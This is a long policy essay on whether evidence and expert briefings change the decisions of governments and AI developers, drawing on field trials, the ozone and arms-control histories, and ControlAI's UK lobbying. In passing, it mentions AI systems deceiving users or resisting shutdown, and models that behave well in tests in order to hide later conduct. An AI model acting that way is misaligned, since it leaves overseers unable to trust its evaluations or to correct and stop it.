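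Work with local leaders comes closest to linking better evidence to better outcomes. Crowley and Scott describe an experiment with more than 400 people from schools, police forces and parents' organisations who were trying to reduce youth drug use. Leaders who took part in structured meetings became twice as likely as the control group to identify a programme with good evidence behind it, and later work found that the approach could prevent misuse of opioids, cannabis and alcohol. Researchers could show this because teenage drug use is common enough to measure within a few years.

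### How officials read what they are given

Even an official who wants evidence may misread it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people, some at development-bank workshops and offices and others by video call. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each participant predicted how much a hypothetical aid programme would raise school enrolment, saw invented study results that were either better or worse than the prediction, and then predicted again.

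Vivalt and Coville found that people gave more weight to good news than to bad. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the new result) to 1 (adopting it completely), good news received 0.17 more weight (standard error 0.06) when the analysis allowed for some noise in the answers. When Vivalt and Coville kept only the answers between 0 and 1, just over half of the total, the difference shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Hjort and colleagues found no such difference among Brazilian officials, so the bias may depend on the setting.

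Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a result was, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. But when 308 of them divided money between real programmes, knowing that one person's choices would be carried out, less precise results for cash transfers reduced the share they gave to that programme by 8 percentage points. Most of the difference went to further research.

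In a simulation, Vivalt and Coville estimated how the two biases would affect a typical person who had read six studies. That person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1, and the range they considered plausible would be about a third too narrow. This overconfidence seems a more serious error than the overestimate. Policymakers were also overconfident at the start: they were more certain of their predictions than researchers were, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in bias between policymakers, aid staff and researchers, so it is not clear that handing the decision to experts would remove the problem.

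Training may help. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with an elite academy in Pakistan that trains new "deputy ministers", civil servants who will make and advise on policy. The academy admits about 200 a year, and almost all of one year's intake took part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a textbook on telling cause from correlation or a self-help book. Participants then watched lectures by their book's author, wrote graded essays about the book and discussed it in a workshop.

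Six months later, the econometrics group rated quantitative evidence as 50% more important than the self-help group did. They were willing to spend four times as much public money on a randomised trial and half as much on correlational data. In a policy exercise that offered a choice between treating children for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, 40% of the econometrics group chose deworming before reading a summary of a trial that favoured it, and 80% chose it afterwards. The self-help group did not shift towards deworming, and some of its members moved their estimates in the opposite direction from the evidence.

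These are very large effects for a book and a workshop. The course counted towards the civil servants' graduation, which gave them a strong reason to absorb its lessons and perhaps to repeat them. They also did better on national research-methods and policy exams that the research team had not requested, so at least some of the learning was real. It is harder to judge whether their beliefs about deworming became more accurate, because its long-run benefits are disputed. A 2019 Cochrane review by Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, *Public health deworming programmes for soil-transmitted helminths in children living in endemic areas*, found little or no benefit from mass treatment on most measures. The civil servants learned to give more weight to a particular kind of evidence, which improves their judgement if that evidence is sound.

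### Cities that ignored their own results

If lack of evidence were the main obstacle, governments would adopt changes that had worked in their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. The trials tested changes to letters and emails, such as simplifying a notice about an unpaid traffic fine. Adoption should have been easy, because city staff had helped design the changes, the changes cost little, and any political objections had been dealt with beforehand.

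Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested version in only 27% of cases. They had adopted 25% of the versions that appeared to do harm, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those that clearly worked. They adopted versions with the largest effects more often (38%) than those with the smallest (17%), but with so few trials this difference could be chance.

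Whether the city already sent the letter made far more difference. Adoption was 67% (14 of 21) where the trial had only changed the wording of an existing letter, and 12% (6 of 52) where the letter was new. Academics and behavioural specialists whom the team had asked for forecasts expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. An existing letter already has a budget, a member of staff and a send date, whereas a new one goes out again only if somebody decides to send it.

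This comparison was not randomised, so letters that cities already sent may have differed from new ones in other ways. But the gap was about as large when the team compared trials within the same city, and it also appeared for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. When asked what would help them adopt successful changes, city employees ranked a push from senior decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed data from the Brazilian trial and estimated that the session had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent some kind of reminder, although they note that another model could explain the pattern.

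### Small networks and large treaties

We can't tell from the trials whether experts have ever influenced governments on an issue as contentious as AI. For that we need historical cases, and political scientists have collected several under the heading of epistemic communities, a term Peter Haas popularised in a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, agree on what counts as evidence, and claim the authority to advise on policy. Unlike members of a scientific discipline, they also share values and a practical goal, which makes them partly advocates.

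Haas's own case study, *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), is about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Haas argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, many of them in American agencies and the UN Environment Programme, influenced how soon the controls came and how strict they were, mainly by winning over the US government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Their change of position then altered the situation for other governments and companies. The argument for targeting a few institutions on AI is very similar.

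Self-interest could explain much of the same history. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so American companies had reason to want their European competitors restricted too, and DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes. In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Sprinz and Vaahtoranta explain countries' positions by how much damage each expected and how much the controls would cost it. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin argues that scientists were often reluctant to recommend policy, and that officials who turned their findings into arguments had more influence. She also stresses the effect of the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985.

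In all these accounts, the science was necessary, because neither a government nor DuPont could have known its interests without it. The accounts differ on whether the network achieved more than publishing the findings alone would have. Haas's evidence on the order of events makes it likely that the network had some influence, but doesn't show how much.

The last step of the chain is unusually clear. In its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022*, the World Meteorological Organization expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

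Nuclear arms control is a closer parallel to AI because the experts were reasoning about a catastrophe that had never happened. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler traces the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to a small group of American scientists and strategists, including the economist Thomas Schelling. They argued that missile defences could make war more likely. A country might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down the missiles its rival had left, and the rival would build more missiles to get through. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected the idea that defending one's own people could be wrong. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each side to two defensive sites. Adler argues that this happened because the American government adopted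 the group's theory and the theory spread to Soviet experts and leaders through scientific meetings and official talks.

There were other reasons to sign. Missile defence was expensive and might not have worked, and the US Senate had come within one vote of blocking it in 1969. Soviet leaders may also have wanted to stop a race they expected to lose. The treatment of missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads in the same negotiations also supports the sceptics. These missiles make a first strike more attractive, so the theory that counted against missile defences counted against them too. Many of the same experts opposed the missiles, but the missiles worked, the armed forces wanted them, and the 1972 agreements left them unrestricted. The experts' ideas seem to have prevailed where the opposing interests were weaker.

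### Iraq's missing weapons

A network of experts can also agree on something false. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, search teams found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

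Intelligence analysts fit the definition of an epistemic community fairly well, and their shared habits were part of the reason their estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was wrong. Iraq had hidden weapons before, so analysts assumed it was doing so again and took the shortage of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up and whom American analysts had not interviewed. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were more likely for rockets than for enriching uranium, but the opposite view prevailed in the estimate.

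The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. Paul Pillar, who oversaw intelligence analysis on the Middle East at the time, argues in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and used the intelligence to justify it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argues in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that the analysts' inference was reasonable given Iraq's past. He thinks better methods would have made them less certain but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

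If Pillar is right, accurate intelligence would have changed little. One episode supports his view. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. His inspectors were a small group of experts with direct access to the sites and to the world's most powerful governments. They were right, but the invasion still began less than two weeks later.

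### Why famous successes mislead

Haas and Adler began with treaties that governments had signed and looked for the experts behind them. They would have found some whether or not the experts had any influence, because nearly every field of policy has a network of specialists with a proposal. If governments accepted one expert proposal in five for reasons unrelated to the experts, there would still be an active network behind each accepted proposal, just as there would be behind the rejected ones. A historian who studied only the accepted proposals could easily conclude that networks are powerful.

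A very well-connected network of scientists failed to bring atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. In 1946 a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, drafted a plan to do this. The American government took a version of it to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union rejected it. The scientists had great prestige and had persuaded their own government on many points, but they could do little about the rivalry between the two countries.

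Trials have a milder form of the same problem. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial, and they say this probably increased adoption. DellaVigna and colleagues avoided this bias by following up every trial the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office had run with these cities, whether or not it had succeeded, which may be partly why their results are less encouraging.

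### What could carry over to AI risk

The effect sizes almost certainly do not carry over to AI risk. A mayor who learned about reminder letters was offered an inexpensive policy with a measured benefit, and no one was paying lobbyists to oppose it. An official who learns about AI risk hears widely differing estimates of a harm that has not occurred, and the remedies would cost large companies money. The audience's politics can matter even on less contentious subjects, as Purtle, Nelson and colleagues found when they sent American state legislators material about childhood adversity (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, 2022). If a 45-minute session raised adoption of an inexpensive, popular policy by 10 percentage points, we should expect a much smaller effect from a briefing on whether to delay a profitable product.

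The finding that officials will listen probably carries over to AI risk, at least for narrow factual questions. Brazilian mayors gave up their time, and other officials gave up lottery tickets, for research that a trusted organisation had made easy to understand. Officials could learn in the same way what a particular safety test measures or how often a safeguard has failed. The trials give much less reason to think their estimates of the chance of catastrophe would improve, because in every trial the researchers had a study result to show, and there is no equivalent for AI risk.

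DellaVigna and colleagues' result may be the most useful, because it concerns how organisations work and has little to do with what the letters said. If it holds for AI, a new safety check is more likely to last when it changes something an institution already does, such as a purchasing form or a test that a developer runs before each release. A recommendation that needs a new office would be less likely to last, as new letters were in the study. However, the gap between new and existing letters was measured in routine city correspondence, so its size may differ for AI, and a determined opponent can also stop a change to a form.

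Overconfidence is likely to be worse in judgments about AI. Vivalt and Coville's participants were too certain even when they saw the margin of error, and forecasts of AI catastrophe seldom come with a meaningful one. The participants responded better to sample sizes than to the equivalent confidence intervals, so a briefer could tell officials how many models a test covered instead of only calling the result uncertain.

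Training like Mehmood and colleagues' could even lead officials to take AI risk less seriously. It taught civil servants to pay more for randomised trials and less for weaker kinds of evidence. Most of the case for extreme AI risk rests on theory, analogy and laboratory demonstrations, so an official with this training might reasonably discount it. A course for AI policy would have to teach officials to weigh evidence when no trial is possible, and none of these studies tested that.

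Analysts knew that Iraq had deceived weapons inspectors in the past, and they took the lack of evidence for weapons as a sign of more deception. Some AI researchers worry that an advanced model might behave well in tests to hide what it would do later. They may be right, but someone who accepts this can treat a passed test as proof of deception, and then no result could lower their estimate of the risk. To avoid the analysts' mistake, a group advising governments would need to say beforehand which results would make it less worried.

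## What have efforts to inform governments about AI risk achieved?

The best-documented campaign to brief legislators about AI risk is ControlAI's in the UK. ControlAI, a non-profit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything), which it thinks could cause human extinction. Its staff also ask the politicians they brief to support a conclusion, so the campaign is advocacy. Other organisations have placed experts inside governments, and several governments have set up their own scientific bodies, but there is less evidence about what those efforts changed.

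### From cold emails to a signed statement

ControlAI describes its method as a funnel with five stages: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. Those who sign its short text acknowledge that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the UK to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

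García Martínez, who leads the campaign's work with UK politicians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that progress was slow at first. She had no contacts in Parliament when the campaign began, and staffers and MPs who saw the draft statement told her that nobody would sign one containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters took the greatest political risk and were the hardest to find. The number then grew steadily with each briefing. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and each new signature took less effort.

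By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, all but 14 of them to politicians in person. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The fullest evaluation is a 2026 forum post, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. It reports that by 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. About three full-time advisers did this work, out of a total staff of 9 to 15. The published total has barely moved since. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at "more than 125" at the end of July, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel still wrote "over 125" in September. Either recruitment has slowed or ControlAI has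 stopped updating the figure while it works on legislation.

### What the conversion rate leaves out

Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that 48.5% of the UK politicians the organisation briefs go on to support its campaign. This figure includes only politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign. It excludes those who signed after an email or before the briefing started.

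This makes it a fairer measure of the briefings, but it also means that many signatures came about in other ways. If all 160 meetings had been with different, undecided politicians, a 48.5% rate would have produced 78 of the 125 signatures, leaving 47 from other sources. lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Many of the others probably came through colleagues or from people who needed little persuading.

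The rate also doesn't cover politicians who never agreed to meet. Andrea says the campaign started with cold outreach to all lawmakers. The UK's four legislatures have roughly 1,700 members, so the signatories are about 7% of the people ControlAI hoped to reach. Politicians who accept an invitation are likely to be more interested or more worried than those who ignore it. Hjort and colleagues avoided this problem in Brazil by including invited mayors who didn't attend, but ControlAI has no comparison group.

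How much ControlAI achieved depends on whether the signatories of its statement would have come to the same view anyway. lgonza and the co-author concede that they do not know. They still think ControlAI was clearly the main cause, because politicians in no other country had acknowledged the risk so strongly. But the UK differs from other countries in other ways too. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, and it has other campaigners. PauseAI UK (2026) says it helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and coordinated a letter signed by over 60 politicians. García Martínez herself gives some of the credit to the spread of deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

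The signatures also don't show what anyone learned. A politician can sign out of sympathy or because a trusted colleague has, though García Martínez treats a public stance as evidence that a politician understands the issue. Signatories don't have to estimate the risk, and the statement's opening sentence only reports what other people have said, so someone who thought extinction extremely unlikely could agree with that sentence.

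ControlAI could have measured some of what politicians learned quite easily. García Martínez recalls that they were very surprised to hear that when AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. Asking them about this before the briefing and again a few months later would have shown whether it had corrected a factual mistake. Answers about her other claim, that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, would be much harder to score because experts disagree about it.

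### Eight other campaigns

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The authors disclose all of this and published their figures, so readers can check the comparison.

The main result is that ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year, or about 31 per adviser. The table compares this with rates for the other campaigns, calculated from the evaluation's figures. Two of those campaigns recruited local councillors or voters, so their rates would not be a useful comparison.

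| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | 125 politicians | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 118 | 6–12 |
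| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 MPs at its peak | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on development | 375 politicians | 9 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 councillors | – | – |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledged to vote on climate | 223,737 voters | – | – |

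ControlAI's rate depends on when the campaign began. The evaluation dates the start to December 2024, but that may only be the first month covered by ControlAI's own report on its results. García Martínez says she began briefing politicians in September and did so systematically from November. The rate is still high with either earlier date, at 83 signatories a year (28 per adviser) counting from November, or 75 (25 per adviser) counting from September.

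Who the signatories are matters more. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, whereas Zero Hour's includes only MPs and peers. Counting only MPs and peers, ControlAI recruited about 70 a year, or 23 per adviser. This is faster than Zero Hour overall but near the bottom of Zero Hour's range per member of staff, so it is doubtful that briefings used staff time more efficiently in this case. The People's Pledge recruited only MPs. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after sixteen months, or 35 a year, which is well under half the People's Pledge's rate.

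The campaigns also asked for different things. An MP can sign a parliamentary motion very easily, so the Big Ask's total is less impressive than it looks. lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as fairly demanding because it was new and somewhat controversial. It may have been easier for Labour politicians to accept, since their party's 2024 manifesto had already promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

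The eight campaigns were chosen by hand for variety, and all are described as well known and relatively successful. This sets ControlAI a high standard, but some of the yearly averages are unfair to the older organisations because they spread the total over as much as 40 years, including long periods of slow recruitment. Comparing every campaign's first sixteen months would be better.

The Big Ask got its climate bill into the government's programme within 18 months, and the bill became law two years later. The campaign had the support of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs. ControlAI has recruited politicians quickly without comparable support, but according to the evaluation, many campaigns win politicians' support and then stall before changing the law.

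### The amendment and the bill

Parliament discussed superintelligence more after the campaign began. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, the House of Lords held a debate on 8 January 2026 that Lord Fairfax, one of ControlAI's signatories, had secured. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt opened another debate, on an international moratorium, by thanking ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). His thanks are better evidence of the campaign's influence than ControlAI's claim that its work led to both debates.

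In March, Sobel proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped to draft it, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement. Supporters called it a "kill switch" because it concerned powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. However, the text in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) says only that regulations "may" give a minister these powers, so a minister would still have had to write the regulations. The power would also have covered only AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services, so it probably would not have covered a model that a developer was still testing internally.

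The UK AI kill switch amendment would have required ministers to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including the development of a class of dangerous systems. The amendment describes this class and says that it includes those "described as 'superintelligent AI'", but does not define superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that it does, and that it could be the first law to do so.

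The Commons debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted on three other amendments, rejected each by at least 84 votes, and then passed the bill. Sobel's clause therefore very probably lapsed without a vote. The bill then went to the Lords, where peers were proposing further changes in August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). A peer could revive the idea there.

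Sobel tried again on 8 September by introducing his own bill, which ControlAI had drafted with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, allow officials to monitor work that might lead to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support, but MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use them to raise awareness of an issue.

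The government has not moved towards ControlAI's position. In December 2025 Sobel complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that it had still not introduced a bill on advanced AI. When a peer asked about superintelligence, a minister replied that the government does not "speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions", according to Hansard. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in July 2026 another minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a planned bill on regulation for growth. The prime minister who took office that summer did appoint an AI minister who attends cabinet. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, welcomed the appointment, but there is no evidence that the campaign caused it.

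### Backbenchers and ministers

This may be partly because ControlAI mostly briefed people who don't make the decisions. British governments control most of Parliament's timetable and can usually win votes in the Commons, so ministers decide which bills become law. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office, but the great majority of its meetings were with ordinary MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures.

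lgonza and the co-author counted ministerial meetings about AI in official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, against 28 for all non-industry groups together. (A ratio of 8.7 to 1 implies about 36 non-industry meetings, so the two counts don't quite agree.)

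These records show who had contact with ministers, but little about what the contact achieved. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, and some of those companies warn about AI risk themselves. The count also compares ministers' meetings with a campaign aimed at Parliament, as the paper notes. Even so, it suggests that the politicians with the least power to act were the easiest to reach.

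One ControlAI employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the Canadian Parliament held hearings on superintelligence that ControlAI credits to its work. In the United States, ControlAI staff met 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on weaker rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

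### Placing experts in government

An outside briefer has perhaps an hour with a politician, while an expert on the staff can answer questions every day and comment on drafts before anyone else sees them. Two American non-profits try to supply such experts. TechCongress, founded by former congressional aide Travis Moore, has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people with expertise in AI, biosecurity and other technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

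These fellowships certainly put fellows in contact with policymakers. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress and stayed on as an adviser on privacy and cyber security. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that current and former Horizon fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on congressional committees. He was concerned that they might focus policy on the risks feared by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded much of the programme. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

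Neither Bordelon nor the organisations show that a fellow's advice changed a decision about AI. The organisations publish placements, alumni careers and testimonials from the offices, which would look much the same if the fellows had made little difference to policy. A senator who asks for an AI expert would probably work on AI without one. No public evaluation appears to compare these offices with similar ones that wanted a fellow and did not get one, or fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

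Research on ordinary staff gives a little indirect support. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) found that members of Congress with more experienced legislative staff made more progress with their bills. This is a correlation, and the study measured experience in Congress, which a machine-learning researcher in her first year there lacks despite her technical knowledge.

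Placements are also easy to undo. The Biden administration recruited more than 200 AI specialists into federal agencies in less than a year. Recently hired federal staff have little job protection, and the new administration dismissed large numbers of them in early 2025. In the UK, Lord Hunt told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the government had just announced a scheme to bring AI experts into Whitehall. Such a scheme can help officials adopt AI faster just as easily as it can help them judge risks.

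### Official scientific bodies

The UK went further than most countries by setting up its own technical organisation, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 to test advanced models, research safety and share information. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests companies' models, often before release, but it is not a regulator and cannot block their release.

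The minister who spoke in July 2026 said that the institute ensures the government has the best understanding of what models can do. The government is assessing its own institute here, but the claim is plausible, since few other governments employ as many people who can test a frontier model. It is harder to find a government decision that depended on the institute's test results. Financial regulators around the world have recently warned about the risks of frontier AI to companies' systems and data, and Pinsent Masons reports that these warnings followed disclosures by the institute and by AI companies. The timing suggests that the institute had some influence, but the companies' disclosures might have been enough to prompt the warnings, which don't commit anyone to act.

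The institute may also lack information it needs. Another amendment to the cyber security bill would have required the UK's national cyber incident team to send the institute technical details of any reported incident that materially involved machine learning within 72 hours. MPs did not vote on this amendment either. One peer worried that while the institute was working out what AI does, nobody was working out what AI should do. She asked the government to set up an inquiry like the one into human embryology that the philosopher Mary Warnock began in 1982.

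At about the same time, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests and guidance. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security and American competitiveness.

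That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and much easier for attackers to hijack. Lutnick cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The testing may well have been sound, but the results supported a policy the administration already favoured, so his use of them doesn't show that evidence could have changed his mind. His response to an unwelcome result about an American model would have been a better test of that.

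The International AI Safety Report has a wider audience. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit in the UK, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Around 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report deliberately doesn't recommend policies. This makes it easier for governments that disagree to accept a common account of the evidence, but it also makes the report's influence hard to trace, because governments have no recommendations to adopt.

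The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a decision linked to the report. Developers who sign it agree to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control over a model. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it, so the report's findings reached the drafters. But the EU had already committed to a code in its AI Act of 2024, before the report's first full edition was published, and Bengio would have brought much of the same knowledge without the report.

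The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and are tasked with publishing a yearly summary of the evidence on non-military AI, without prescribing policy. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel may eventually help countries that cannot afford a testing institute, but it is too early to judge its influence.

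California provides a clearer example of official expert advice affecting a law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models legally responsible for preventing catastrophic harm, and he asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, already had a narrower one under way. Soon after the report appeared, he added transparency and incident-reporting rules that followed its recommendations, and Newsom signed the amended bill in September 2025.

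Given the order of events, the report probably shaped the law's content. It may also have given the governor a respectable way to accept a weaker version of a bill he had rejected. Either way, the academics had an advantage that ControlAI lacked, because the person making the decision had asked for their advice and needed a bill to sign.

### Governments that knew and chose otherwise

American federal policy is the strongest evidence that informing a government is not enough. By the end of 2024, the United States had a safety institute, agreements with two leading developers, and an executive order requiring companies to report safety test results for their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris for which Bengio's group had prepared its report, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that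 he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

Warnings continued in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the UN about AI's potentially catastrophic capabilities. The same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Congress had done little to restrain the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times. The president had very likely heard the case for concern, since the people building the technology were making it in public.

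The US administration opposes general oversight of AI, but it is still willing to restrict who can use a particular model. The British MP Chi Onwurah told the Commons in June 2026 that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. She did not give the government's reasons.

A refusal to regulate also doesn't prove that officials' beliefs are inaccurate. They may have considered the evidence and judged the risk small, as many experts do. Or they may accept that the risk is serious but fear something else more. Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which competition between the United States and China ends in catastrophe. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might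 not pause as well.

Vance gave no estimate of the risk, so his answer doesn't settle whether Finnveden is right that such a race would stop if everyone involved saw the danger. But it suggests that one side's estimate may matter less than what it expects the other side to do. An American official convinced of the danger would still need some reason to believe that Chinese officials were convinced too and would act on it.

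## Can AI developers be brought to judge their own risks more accurately?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies kept building more capable models afterwards.

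There are three plausible explanations for why the leaders of AI companies continue with risky development. They may misjudge the risk, perhaps by trusting their safeguards too much. They may judge it correctly but feel unable to stop because a rival would carry on. Or they may judge it correctly and accept it because they think the benefits are worth it. Only misjudgement is an epistemic failure that better evidence could correct. A company that feels bound by competition needs an agreement with its rivals or a law that covers them all. A company that accepts a danger to other people may change course only if it has to pay for the damage.

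In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that this matters more because a sizable number of actors can build it. His answer combines competition with acceptance, but it also depends on a factual belief about how much difference a careful company makes.

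Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if Anthropic keeps building AI and 12% if it leaves the field to less careful companies. He would keep building even though he thought 10% was terrible. Convincing him that the true figure was 20% wouldn't change his decision if he also thought it would be 22% without Anthropic. His decision depends on the two-point difference, and a company can't easily be impartial about whether its own participation makes the world safer.

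The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes that difference. He argues that Amodei has to believe good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptably small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He also thinks Anthropic's race to build the most capable systems encourages others to race. If he is right, the company's participation could raise the risk, and its leaders would be factually mistaken even if their overall estimate of the danger was accurate.

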